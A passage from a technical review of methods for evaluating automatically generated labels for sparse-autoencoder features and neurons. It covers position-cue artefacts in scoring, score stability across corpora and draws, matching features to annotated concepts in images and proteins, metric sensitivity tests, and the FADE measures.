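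A scorer trained on centred passages is more likely to pick up position cues. Chen trained a small text encoder on the stored passages of 360 features to predict which tokens activate a feature, then tested it on 100 other features. It scored 0.526 with the labels, while a copy trained without any labels scored 0.438, or 83% of that. On passages with no position cue, the version with labels scored only 0.193. Choi and colleagues trained their fine-tuned simulator on a different kind of data, but any scorer fine-tuned on centred passages carries this risk.

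### The same tests without the cues

Chen's remedy for fuzzing is to give each negative a set of marks copied from a positive of the same length. This works because of a general limit on what anyone can infer from marks alone:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \text{TV}(P_+, P_-)\big)$$

$P_+$ and $P_-$ are the distributions of marks in positives and negatives. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. With identical distributions, no rule based on marks can do better than 0.5 on average.

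With matched marks, the counting rule fell from 0.969 to 0.499 and the middle-token rule from 0.979 to 0.494. Chen then ran Llama 3.1 70B on both sets of passages. It scored 0.861 with the original marks, and matched marks changed that by only 0.001, so it had evidently been basing its answers on the label and the text. Google's Gemma 3 27B improved by 0.028, although a quarter of its replies were too badly formatted for the code to read.

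For simulation, Chen built new 64-token passages for 49 GPT-2 features, cutting the text at a random distance from the peak. The middle-token prediction then scored 0.003. Jev scored 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 when Chen shuffled the labels among the features. The score of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, also depended on the labels, falling from 0.194 to 0.019 when Chen shuffled them.

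Chen counts a score as evidence about a label only if the scorer beats every label-free rule on the same passages and no longer does so when the label is shuffled. Jev easily beat the fixed-position rules. It also beat $\eta$, which was 0.166 on these passages, but that margin could be chance, given the number of tests.

While building the passages, Chen found that recomputed activations closely matched Neuronpedia's only when the text began with the special token that language models normally receive there. The median correlation was 0.978 with the token and 0.082 without it. When the token is missing, the first ordinary word gets a very large activation vector, and the SAE's features respond mostly to that vector.

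### Levels and orderings

Jev's average score was 0.478 on Neuronpedia's stored passages and 0.331 on the new ones. The new passages remove the position cue, but they are also much longer. When Chen varied length and position separately, using 17 tokens instead of 64 raised the score by 0.084, while centring the peak lowered it by 0.006. A simulation score therefore means little unless the reader knows the passage length.

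The order of the features was more stable. Jev's scores on the two sets had a rank correlation of 0.73, and Chen's preregistered test found no evidence that the position cue had reordered the features. However, the test may have been too weak to detect reordering. Chen checked this by inserting the middle token twice as an artificial cue. This raised the scores but hardly changed the ranking, so there was no reordering for the test to detect, and it is still unknown how large a reordering would have to be for the test to detect it.

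The same issue could affect published comparisons between SAEs. Paulo and colleagues reported median fuzzing scores of 0.76 for an SAE with 131,000 features and 0.73 for one with 16,000, both trained on Gemma 2 9B. The counting rule does slightly worse on the larger SAE, so a scorer that counted marks would have narrowed this gap. In a rerun with Llama as the scorer, matching the marks changed the gap by only 0.004. The marks therefore don't explain the published order. The rerun didn't reproduce that order, since Llama scored the smaller SAE slightly higher with either kind of marks, though the difference could be chance.

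Chen concludes only that, on passages with such cues, the level of a score is weak evidence about the label. The audit does not show that any published ranking of features or SAEs is wrong.

### Changing one setting at a time

A cue that is present in every run has no effect on how much scores vary between runs, and a score can be free of cues and still change every time someone repeats the test. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measures this second problem. The Zürich team used SAEs for Pythia-160M and for Apertus-8B, a multilingual Swiss model, and aimed for about 250 active features in each experiment. They changed one thing at a time:

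- the corpus, choosing between the Pile (a large mixed collection on which the SAEs were trained), a cleaned web crawl called C4, Wikipedia and computer code from GitHub;
- the random draw, with five different samples of ten passages from the hundred that activated the feature most strongly;
- the labeller, either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini;
- the wording, using the original label and three paraphrases of it;
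- the SAE design, comparing BatchTopK, Matryoshka and standard SAEs.

Gemini Flash was always the scorer. For each condition the team computed simulation, detection and fuzzing scores, as well as purity, which measures whether a feature's strong activations are confined to the labelled concept. They then estimated how much of the variation each choice accounted for. The percentages below add up to about 100 without including differences between features, so they only compare the five choices with each other.

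| Score | Model | Corpus | Draw | Labeller | Wording | SAE design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Pythia | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Simulation | Apertus | 39 | 47 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Detection | Pythia | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Detection | Apertus | 46 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| Fuzzing | Pythia | 48 | 11 | 11 | 29 | 0 |
| Fuzzing | Apertus | 29 | 8 | 6 | 57 | 0 |
| Purity | Pythia | 24 | 63 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
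| Purity | Apertus | 23 | 62 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

Together, the four settings matter more than SAE design for every score on both models. Some percentages in the paper's text differ from those in its table (for example, 59% instead of 50% for the draw on Pythia's simulation scores), but the conclusion is the same.

The comparison probably understates the importance of SAE design. Average simulation scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.76 across the three Pythia designs and from 0.57 to 0.71 across the four corpora. The averages therefore differ about as much between designs as between corpora, yet the table attributes 38% of the variation to the corpus and 2% to design. Most of the corpus share must come from individual features whose scores change between corpora without changing the average. Design can't produce this kind of variation in the data, because different SAEs have different features and a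 feature can't be tracked from one SAE to another. Comparing the average scores of two SAEs, with every other setting fixed, is therefore more reliable than the table suggests.

### How consistently features keep their scores

The Zürich team used the intraclass correlation (ICC) to measure whether a feature keeps its score when a setting changes:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

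The numerator is the variance between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of a single feature's score across conditions. If each feature's score stays the same across conditions, the ICC is 1. If scores vary as much across conditions as they do between features, the ICC is 0.5, and the team calls anything lower poor. Each cell below gives the ICC for Pythia and then for Apertus.

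| What changes | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw | -0.02, -0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | -0.01, -0.08 |
| Labeller | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Except for fuzzing, the scores are stable when only the wording changes and much less stable when the passages change. Detection is the most stable overall, mainly because it changes little with a new labeller or new wording, but its ICC for random draws is still far below 0.5.

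*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* interprets the negative values for simulation as rankings that agree less than chance would produce. There is a more ordinary explanation. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, work out what happens to this version of the ICC when some runs give higher scores than others across the board. With $k$ runs, it then estimates

$$\frac{\sigma_r^2 - \sigma_c^2/k}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_c^2 + \sigma_v^2 - \sigma_c^2/k}$$

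where $\sigma_r^2$ is the variance between features, $\sigma_c^2$ the variance of the shifts that affect a whole run, and $\sigma_v^2$ the remaining noise. Large enough shifts make the result negative even if every run ranks the features in a similar order.

The shifts in this study were large. Average simulation scores in the five Pythia draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and -0.12. In the five Apertus draws they were 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and -0.13, almost the same sequence. The two models have unrelated features, so the cause is probably something the two sets of draws shared, such as how the code assembled each batch of passages. Estimating the ICC without the shifts, using the published averages and standard deviations, gives roughly 0.12 for Pythia and 0.04 for Apertus, which is no longer negative but still very poor.

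### Which features make the top ten

Researchers often use scores to pick out a few features for closer study. To see whether they would pick the same ones again, the team took the $k$ highest-scoring features under two conditions, $A$ and $B$, and computed the overlap:

$$J_k = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}, \qquad J_k^{\text{chance}} = \frac{k}{2N-k}$$

The lift is the observed overlap between two lists divided by the overlap expected by chance, so it is 1 if the lists overlap no more than random lists would. For example, if the number of features $N$ is 240, two top-ten lists that share three features contain 17 distinct features, so their overlap is 3/17, or 0.18. Random lists would have an overlap of about 0.02, so the lift is about 8.

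Shifts that affect a whole run equally don't change this measure. When the team redrew the passages, the lift for simulation's top ten was 0.82 on Pythia and 0.97 on Apertus, so the ten best features in one draw were no more likely than any others to be among the ten best in the next. Detection did little better, with a lift of 2.09 on Pythia and 0.99 on Apertus. When only the wording changed, about nine of the ten best features by detection on Pythia stayed in the top ten.

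Scores can vary between draws even when the label stays the same, so monitoring the labels does not reveal the problem. For one Pythia feature, three of the five draws produced the same label, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", but its simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73 and -0.01. Because the labels were identical, the difference can only come from the test passages or the scorer's inconsistency.

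Some of this instability may be specific to how *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* ran its tests. The paper describes simulation as predicting every token, but the prompt it prints asks for one number per passage. If the team used that prompt as printed, each score is based on only a few numbers and would be unstable. The printed detection prompt asks whether tokens are mislabelled, which is the question for fuzzing. Detection used about ten passages of each kind with yes-or-no answers, so its scores can only change in steps of 0.05. Many features therefore tie, and which of them make the top ten is partly arbitrary.

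The team's conclusion that fuzzing is unreliable under every condition, and shouldn't be used alone, needs similar caution. Their average fuzzing scores were all between 0.51 and 0.57, where guessing gives 0.5, while Paulo and colleagues got medians of around 0.76. If nearly every feature scores close to chance, a second run has few differences between features to reproduce, and the ICC will be low however careful the scorer is. Fuzzing still had the highest lift of the four scores when the team redrew the passages, at 6.2 on Pythia and 4.5 on Apertus.

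### When a change of corpus should change the score

A good label should still fit a new sample from the same corpus, but a feature can respond to different things in a different corpus. One Pythia feature got a label about descriptions of products, services or technical processes on the Pile, with a simulation score of 0.81. On Wikipedia, its label was about disclosures and directives, and the score fell to 0.44. This could reflect a real difference in what the feature does on the two kinds of text, which a researcher would want to know about.

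The Zürich team accepts this, but argues that it can't explain the poor agreement between the Pile and C4, which are both largely general web text. The lift they cite for this pair, 0.68, is also the figure in their table for all pairs of corpora on Pythia, so the evidence for this pair is less clear than it seems.

The effect of changing the corpus should be compared with the effect of drawing new passages from the same corpus, since a new corpus also brings new passages. For simulation, the ICC was no lower across corpora than across draws from a single corpus, so noise from the choice of passages could account for most of the apparent effect of the corpus. The comparison is only rough, because one experiment used the ten strongest passages and the other sampled from the top hundred. Several draws from each corpus would settle the question, because a domain-specific feature's scores should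 differ more between corpora than between draws.

### Why the two audits disagree about rankings

Differences between the experiments may explain why Chen found a rank correlation of 0.73 between two sets of passages, while the Zürich team's top-ten lists overlapped no more than chance. Chen gave Jev the same label for both sets, whereas the Zürich team had a new label written for every draw. Jev also predicted a value for every token in each set, or several hundred numbers per feature. When Chen split each set in half, the two halves gave very similar rankings of the features, so the rankings contained little noise.

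A high correlation across all features is easier to achieve than a stable top ten. If the best 30 features have similar scores, a little noise will reshuffle the top of the list without changing the correlation much.

Most of Chen's features had two labels on Neuronpedia, and Chen checked which label scored best on each set of passages. The best label differed between the stored and the new passages for about 29% of features (comparing half of each set), roughly as often as it differed between two halves of the same set (25% to 31%). Ten passages per feature were too few to choose between two labels, let alone to find the ten best features out of 250.

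Rankings of SAEs are less affected by this noise because they average over many features. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, the largest difference between two SAE designs on Pythia was 0.44 standard deviations, on simulation. The same two designs scored almost the same on fuzzing, and no design consistently led on all four scores. A small advantage on one score from one draw is therefore weak evidence that an SAE is better. For individual features, even a large advantage may disappear in another draw.

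### What researchers should report

Chen recommends four practices:

- report the best label-free rule on the same passages next to every score;
- cut passages at a random distance from the peak, and include the special starting token when computing activations;
- give negatives marks that follow the same distribution as the positives' marks;
- report the within-passage part of simulation scores separately.

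The Zürich team's checklist of settings to report lists the name, size and domain of the corpus, the number of activating passages and how the researchers selected them, the number of draws, and the exact version of the labeller. It also includes at least one measure of stability. To assess stability, the team suggests repeating the test with several random draws, and treating the scores with caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or the top-$k$ lift is below 2.

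Both lists omit the scorer, which the Zürich team kept fixed throughout. It belongs on them because Paulo and colleagues found that a smaller scorer gives lower scores.

Repeating the test is affordable. At the prices Paulo and colleagues estimated, five rounds of fuzzing for 100,000 features would cost about $3,400, slightly less than one round of simulation. A researcher who only wants to know whether the scores are stable can repeat the test on a few hundred features.

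## Features matched to concepts that people have annotated

In the tests so far, a scorer uses an existing label to predict where a feature fires. With annotated data, people instead start by marking which images, or which parts of an image or a protein, contain a concept. A program then looks for the feature that fires in the same places and labels it with the concept's name. No language model has to write or interpret the label, so the result depends on how good the annotations are and how the program measures the match.

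### Neurons and image regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used this approach to label neurons in image classifiers. They merged several datasets into one called Broden, which covers nearly 1,200 objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, most of them outlined pixel by pixel. For each neuron, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of image locations and treated the locations above that level as the region the neuron selects. They compared this region with each annotated concept by intersection over union:

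$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}$$

Here $M_k$ is the region that neuron $k$ selects in an image, $L_c$ is the region annotated with concept $c$, and the sums run over the images. The neuron's label was the concept with the highest IoU, if that IoU exceeded 0.04. This threshold is stricter than it looks, because a neuron that selects 0.5% of all locations cannot get an IoU much above 0.1 with a concept that covers 5% of them.

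Bau and colleagues then paid people to judge the labels of neurons that humans could interpret. In the last convolutional layer, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of the labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 82% of the human labels but only 37% of the automatic ones, because Broden has few names for the simple patterns that early neurons detect.

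As a control, the team also replaced the 256 neurons of the last convolutional layer with random mixtures of them. The mixtures keep all the information in the layer but matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. The matches therefore depend on the particular neurons that training produced, not just on the information in the layer.

### Several features for one attribute

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to SAEs with 128 to 4,096 features, trained on the image models CLIP and DINOv2. They used two datasets. CUB contains photographs of birds annotated for 312 attributes, such as bill shape and breast pattern, and COCO contains everyday scenes annotated for 80 kinds of object.

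An SAE may divide an attribute among several features. Suppose 100 photographs show a striped breast. Feature A fires on 60 of them and on nothing else, so its F1 is 0.75. Feature B fires on 30 of the remaining 40 and on five photographs that don't show a striped breast. If either feature firing counts as a detection, the pair has an F1 of 0.92.

To find groups of features that together match an attribute, Klotz and colleagues pick the feature that best matches it, set aside the images that feature accounts for, and look for the feature that best matches the rest. They stop when adding another feature doesn't improve the group's F1, or when the group has three features. They penalise a feature more for firing on images without the attribute than for missing some images that have it, because other features in the group can cover the missed images.

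Larger SAEs are more likely to contain good matches by chance, so even untrained ones score higher as they grow. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. On this adjusted scale, groups chosen for one of the COCO SAEs scored 0.34 with 256 features and 0.40 with 2,048, even when the groups could have up to ten members. Combining the ten features that scored best individually gave 0.08 and 0.16.

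### Changing one attribute at a time

A feature can match an attribute because of what usually appears alongside that attribute. One COCO feature matched "sports ball", but the four images that activated it most strongly were all related to tennis, and one of them showed no ball.

To separate an attribute from its usual company, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to edit photographs. Their synCUB dataset has 2,933 pairs in which one attribute of a bird changes, for example from a solid to a spotted breast. In the 2,534 pairs of synCOCO, one kind of object disappears from a scene. The team scored the matched features by

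$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{add} - \Delta_{rem}$$

where $\Delta_{add}$ is the share of pairs in which the group matched to the added attribute switches on, minus the share in which it switches off. $\Delta_{rem}$ is the same difference for the group matched to the removed attribute. If the "spotted" group switches on in 60 of 100 pairs and off in five, $\Delta_{add}$ is 0.55. If the "solid" group switches off in 50 and on in ten, $\Delta_{rem}$ is -0.40, and the score is 0.95. The maximum is 2 on synCUB but only 1 on synCOCO, which has no added objects.

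Untrained SAEs scored close to zero. By contrast, an existing measure that compares which images lie close together before and after the SAE gave an untrained SAE a higher score than the trained ones.

Some of the edited images are faulty. Reviewers rejected 36% of the synCOCO pairs that an automatic check had passed, usually because part of the object was still there, so the team inspected every pair it kept. For synCUB, they mainly inspected the pairs that the check had flagged, and they estimate that about 10% of the others are faulty. Features matched to attributes that should have stayed the same also switched on or off in 21% of cases on synCUB and 12% on synCOCO. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low, but 21% is high for images that are supposed to differ in only one attribute.

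### When more features align worse

For CLIP and the bird photographs, the matching scores of BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs peaked at 512 and 256 features respectively, and their TAPAScores followed a similar pattern. The matching scores of TopK SAEs kept rising up to 2,048 features, but their TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. On COCO, matching scores rose with size and then levelled off, while the TAPAScore of three of the four designs eventually declined. Someone who chooses an SAE by its matching score alone could therefore pick one whose features respond less reliably when the attribute itself changes.

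The pattern was weaker for DINOv2, and its Matryoshka SAEs did best on synCUB at the largest sizes. The cause is unclear. Features in a larger SAE may be narrower, so that one responds to spotted breasts on certain species but not when the generator paints spots on another bird. Overfitting may also contribute, since BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed unseen bird photographs less accurately as they grew. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes, but their largest SAE is smaller than almost any SAE for a language model, so their results don't show what size is moderate for language models.

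### Protein features and a curated database

Biologists have annotated proteins for decades, and researchers can use those annotations to check features. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) studied ESM-2, a language model whose tokens are amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. They used a small version with six layers of 320 neurons and trained an SAE with 10,240 features on each layer. Their reference was 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database in which curators mark binding sites, domains (functional sections of a protein) and other regions.

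Domains can be hundreds of amino acids long, while a feature may fire on only one or two of them. One feature fires on two positions in every tyrosine recombinase domain in the test set and nowhere else. It covers just 1.1% of the amino acids in those domains, so its ordinary F1 would be about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore combined two different counts:

- the share of the amino acids activating the feature that lie inside an annotated domain;
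- the share of annotated domains in which the feature fires at least once.

The paper's version of F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is 1 for this feature. A feature matches a concept if its F1 exceeds 0.5 on two separate sets of 25,000 proteins.

By this rule, up to 2,548 features per layer matched a concept, compared with at most 46 neurons. The SAE has 32 times as many features as the layer has neurons, so the shares that matched are much closer, at about 25% of features and 14% of neurons. The features matched 143 different concepts and the neurons matched 15, which is better evidence for the SAE. Having more features also produces more chance matches, but chance is an unlikely explanation here, because when Simon and Zou shuffled ESM-2's weights and trained new SAEs, none of the features matched a biological concept. Hundreds of them did match a particular type of amino acid,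 much like the single-token features that Heap and colleagues found in random language models.

A match can still give a feature the wrong label. Three features matched a barrel-shaped structure found in one family of receptors, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.79 and 0.61. Only the first is specific to that family. The other two are well above the threshold but also fire on similar barrels in other proteins, so "beta barrels" would describe them better.

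### A false positive that was correct

Another feature fires on a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a short pattern shared by a family of enzymes. Every protein that strongly activated it had a Nudix annotation in Swiss-Prot except one, which counted as a false positive under the matching rule. But the surrounding sequence in that protein closely resembled the annotated ones, and InterPro, a separate database, lists a Nudix motif there that Swiss-Prot had missed.

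Such gaps make a feature look worse than it is. If 95 of the 100 sites where a feature fires actually belong to a concept but the database marks only 80, the feature appears to be wrong at 20 sites instead of 5. CUB has the same problem. Klotz and colleagues found a bird with a clearly striped breast that annotators had not marked as striped.

However, some apparent errors come from the features, not the annotators. Three of the four strongest images for "orange upperparts" lacked that annotation because the orange was on the underside of the bird. The features evidently detected the colour but not its position.

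To tell these cases apart, someone has to look at the image or consult another source. If a tester corrected the database wherever a trusted feature disagreed with it, the database would no longer be an independent check on that feature. InterPro provided independent support in the Nudix case, but it confirms only that the protein contains the motif somewhere. In a public review of *InterPLM*, a reviewer asked whether an ordinary search for similar proteins would also have found the missing annotation. If so, the feature is less useful for discovery, but the database was still wrong.

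Laboratory measurements can provide a check independent of annotators. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* (2026) examines mutations that silence features matched to functional annotations. Proteins lost more function in laboratory tests when a mutation silenced such a feature at more positions, even though the researchers had not used those tests to find the features.

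### Measures that miss damaged annotations

Even with perfect annotations, a poor measure can give a bad match a high score. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures by adding two kinds of errors to a correct set of annotations. The missing labels test removes a random half of the positive annotations to imitate a label that is too narrow. The extra labels test, described earlier, doubles the number of positive annotations by adding wrong ones, to imitate a label that is too broad. A measure passes if, in each test, its score drops by more than 0.001 for over 90% of the features.

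In this example, 100 of 100,000 images show the concept, and the feature has an activation of 1 on those 100 and 0 on the rest. With correct annotations, every measure below equals 1. In the table, precision and recall treat the annotations as predictions of where the feature fires, as earlier in the report.

| Measure | Half the annotations removed | Annotations doubled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
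| Recall | 0.50 | 1.00 | fails extra labels |
| Balanced accuracy, AUROC | 0.75 | 0.9995 | fails extra labels |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.50 | fails missing labels |
| Difference in mean activation | 0.9995 | 0.50 | fails missing labels |
| Accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.999 | fails both |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | passes |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 | passes |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 | passes |

As in the pets example, recall and precision each ignore one kind of error. Balanced accuracy, AUROC, accuracy and the difference in means fail because they average some errors over the nearly 100,000 images that neither activate the feature nor show the concept. F1 and IoU leave those images out, so they weigh 100 wrong annotations against 100 right ones. F1 and IoU always rank matches in the same order, because F1 equals $2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$. *Network Dissection* and both SAE studies above used measures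 that pass.

Correlation passes only if the images are a fair sample. A mix of top and random examples like OpenAI's rarely exposes a label that is too broad, as with "2000" and "2001". When Oikarinen and colleagues doubled the annotations for real features, correlation on such a mix (25 of each) dropped for only 60% of them, compared with 99.9% for ordinary correlation.

Two other measures, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve, passed. Passing the tests is only a minimum requirement, though. Adding a constant to all of a feature's activations changes the cosine similarity, even though it doesn't affect whether the label is right.

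### Generating images to fit a label

An annotated dataset can't be used to test a label for a concept it doesn't annotate. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) instead uses an image generator to produce pictures from the label, then compares the neuron's activations on them with its activations on ordinary photographs. Its main score is an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen generated picture activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen photograph. For the output neurons of four classifiers, whose classes are known, correct labels averaged 0.98 or 0.99 and random labels averaged between 0.44 and 0.49.

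Kopf and colleagues then compared three methods for labelling hidden neurons. Labels from CLIP-Dissect and INVERT had average scores between 0.73 and 0.96, depending on the model, while labels from MILAN averaged between 0.44 and 0.65. But MILAN often produces labels such as "white areas" or "nothing", which an image generator can hardly draw, and this may partly explain its low scores.

A second weakness is that some of the ordinary photographs may show the labelled concept and still count as negatives. This barely changes the AUROC used in *CoSy*, which treats the neuron as a classifier of pictures, reversing the roles in the table above. In the example, the AUROC would only fall to 0.9998 if half the annotations were missing. For the same reason, a label that is too narrow hardly lowers the score. If a neuron fires on all cats, pictures generated from "black cat" will activate it more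 than nearly all photographs do, and the label will get an almost perfect score. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend adding a second test for activating inputs outside the label, as Huang and colleagues did for GPT-4's labels.

### Paying people to check labels

People can also annotate images for whatever label a method has produced. Earlier studies usually showed them only the images that activated a neuron most strongly, which amounts to measuring recall. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) instead estimated the correlation across all images. Having three people check every image in their dataset would have cost about $600 per label, and they had 1,000 labels, from five methods applied to 100 neurons in each of two image classifiers. They estimated that random sampling would cost $108,000 to reach the accuracy they wanted,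 and they reached that accuracy for $720.

Most of the saving, a factor of about 30, came from choosing which images to show. If a concept appears in one image in a thousand, 90 random images have only a 9% chance of including it. The team instead picked images with probability roughly proportional to

$$|\bar{a}(x)\,\bar{c}(x)|$$

where $\bar{a}(x)$ is the neuron's standardised activation on image $x$ and $\bar{c}(x)$ is a standardised guess about whether the image shows the concept. The guess came from SigLIP, a model that compares images with text. To keep the estimate fair, each image then counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection.

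The team's method of combining the answers contributed a further factor of about five. Raters were wrong about 13% of the time, so for a rare concept most of the "yes" answers in a random sample would be mistakes. The team therefore used Bayes' rule to update a prior probability with each answer. With a prior of 1%, two "yes" answers raise the probability that the concept is present to only 31%. With a prior of 50% from SigLIP, they raise it to 98%.

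| Method | Where the label comes from | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | concept that best fits the full range of activations | 0.195 |
| CLIP-Dissect | concept that CLIP finds closest to the strongest images | 0.160 |
| MAIA | language-model agent that runs its own experiments | 0.125 |
| INVERT | dataset class that the neuron distinguishes best by AUROC | 0.122 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | language model that describes the strongest images | 0.120 |

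The last three are nearly tied. All the correlations are low, partly because a single concept cannot describe a polysemantic neuron well. Linear Explanations normally combines several concepts, but here it could use only one.

Two of the evaluation's authors developed Linear Explanations. SigLIP may have helped the method win, because the method used SigLIP to find its labels and the evaluation used SigLIP to select images and set the priors. Linear Explanations still came first for both classifiers when the team replaced SigLIP's priors with a fixed 1%. But its lead over the runner-up was only a little more than one standard error each time, so its first place is less secure than it looks from the averages. The raters were not experts. They could recognise a lizard, but this kind of study would need biologists to check a label about the Nudix box.

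### Concepts missing from the list

Bau and colleagues acknowledged that a neuron can't score well if it detects something that Broden doesn't include. The neuron may also get the name of the closest concept in Broden. *Network Dissection* labelled one neuron "crosswalk", but a person who looked at its images described them as "horizontal lines". The neuron may really have overlapped with crosswalks, but someone who trusted the label would not expect it to fire on window blinds.

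In Simon and Zou's study, Swiss-Prot concepts matched fewer than 20% of the features. To label more of them, the team gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet examples of proteins along with their database entries. Claude wrote labels for 1,200 features and used them to predict how strongly new proteins would activate each feature. The median correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.72. How well a label worked was almost unrelated to how well the feature matched Swiss-Prot (a correlation of 0.11), so evidently many unmatched features have a pattern that a label can describe. However, Claude also had the new proteins' database entries when it made its predictions, so it was still relying on what curators had written about them.

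Some features may respond to things that nobody has described yet. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams and colleagues (2025) found protein features that help predict a protein's properties but have no known function, and they suggest that these features may reflect unknown mechanisms. An annotated database can't distinguish such a feature from a meaningless one, since neither matches any annotation.

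Conversely, a concept on the list may have no corresponding feature. For the rare attribute "purple underparts", none of the four images that most strongly activated the matched features showed a bird with that attribute. The SAE may have seen too few examples to learn a feature for it, or CLIP may not represent it clearly. Experimenters know that every planted feature is there to find, but they can't assume this for annotated concepts.

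Adding concepts to the list reduces the first problem, but it makes chance matches more likely and requires more annotation. Matching works best for concepts that people can point to in an image or a sequence, and much less well for abstract ones such as deception, which often have no agreed set of examples.

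## Labels checked against a feature's effects and against other techniques

Recorded activations and annotations both concern the inputs that activate a feature, but steering a model or explaining why it wrote something also requires knowing how the feature affects the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. A labeller that saw those sentences might write "competitive business activity". But raising the feature's activation makes the model more likely to write about war, which someone steering with only the business label would not expect. Both descriptions are accurate, and together they explain the feature better than either does alone, because it promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding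 war".

A label written from activations can differ from a description of the feature's effects because the label reflects only the SAE's encoder, while the feature's effect on later layers comes from its decoder direction. In earlier interchange interventions, GPT-4's labels were little help in finding neurons that affected GPT-2's answers.

### The four measures in FADE

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) grades a label with four measures, three for inputs and one for the output.

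| Measure | Question | What a low score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Does text written to fit the label activate the feature more than random text does? | The label is too imprecise to produce activating text, or wrong |
| Responsiveness | Does natural text that shows the concept activate the feature more than other text does? | The concept has little to do with when the feature fires |
| Purity | Are the strongest activations all on text that shows the concept? | The feature also fires strongly on something outside the label |
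| Faithfulness | Does changing the feature's activation make the model write about the concept? | The label does not describe the feature's effect |

To measure clarity, Puri and colleagues have a language model (usually GPT-4o mini) write passages based on the label, then compare the feature's activations on them with its activations on random natural passages. To measure responsiveness and purity, they have the same language model rate whether natural passages from different parts of the feature's activation range show the concept clearly, partly or not at all, and they discard the partial cases.

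Clarity and responsiveness both equal $|2\,\text{AUROC} - 1|$, so 0 means no separation between the two sets of passages and 1 means perfect separation. Because of the absolute value, a neuron that encodes a concept by activating less than usual can also score high.

Purity is the average precision. The tester sorts the passages by activation and computes

$$\text{AP} = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

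where $p_j$ is the share of passages above threshold $j$ that show the concept, and $r_j$ is the share of all concept passages that lie above it. If three passages show the concept and rank first, second and fourth, purity is (1 + 1 + 3/4)/3, or 0.92. If an unrelated topic takes every other place so that they rank second, fourth and sixth, purity is only 0.5.

For faithfulness, the model continues random passages several times, with the feature's activation changed by a different factor each time. The score is

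$$\frac{\max\big(\max(R) - R_0,\ 0\big)}{1 - R_0}$$

where $R$ lists the share of continuations that show the concept at each factor and $R_0$ is the share when the feature is set to zero. If 2% of continuations mention the concept at zero and 30% do at the best factor, faithfulness is 0.28/0.98, or 0.29.

One of the paper's examples shows why a single measure is not enough. A feature fires on the expression "under someone's belt", but its label is just "belt". Responsiveness and purity are high because the passages that activate the feature contain the word and few other passages mention belts. Clarity is low because a model asked to write about belts rarely uses the idiom. Generated text reveals the "2000 and 2001" problem here too.

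### Neurons and SAE features under FADE

Puri and colleagues applied the measures to 1,000 random features from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, and to the same number from SAEs of two sizes on that layer. They wrote the labels themselves, using passages that strongly activated the features.

| Features | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
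| SAE, 16,000 features | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| SAE, 65,000 features | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

The SAE features responded to fewer unrelated things than the neurons did, as SAE designers hoped, but they were harder to label precisely. Many had labels, such as "belt", that were close to the right concept but too imprecise for text generated from them to activate the feature. The larger SAE did worse on every measure, perhaps because it divides concepts more finely.

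Faithfulness is low throughout. Because the score is the best result across several factors, chance alone can raise it slightly above zero, and a score of 0.01 means practically no effect. The comparison between neurons and SAE features isn't quite fair because Puri and colleagues multiplied each neuron's existing activation but set SAE features to multiples of their highest observed activation, which is a much stronger intervention on most tokens. The measure misses features that suppress a concept, since a concept that is already rare can hardly become rarer. It also doesn't check whether the steered text still makes sense.

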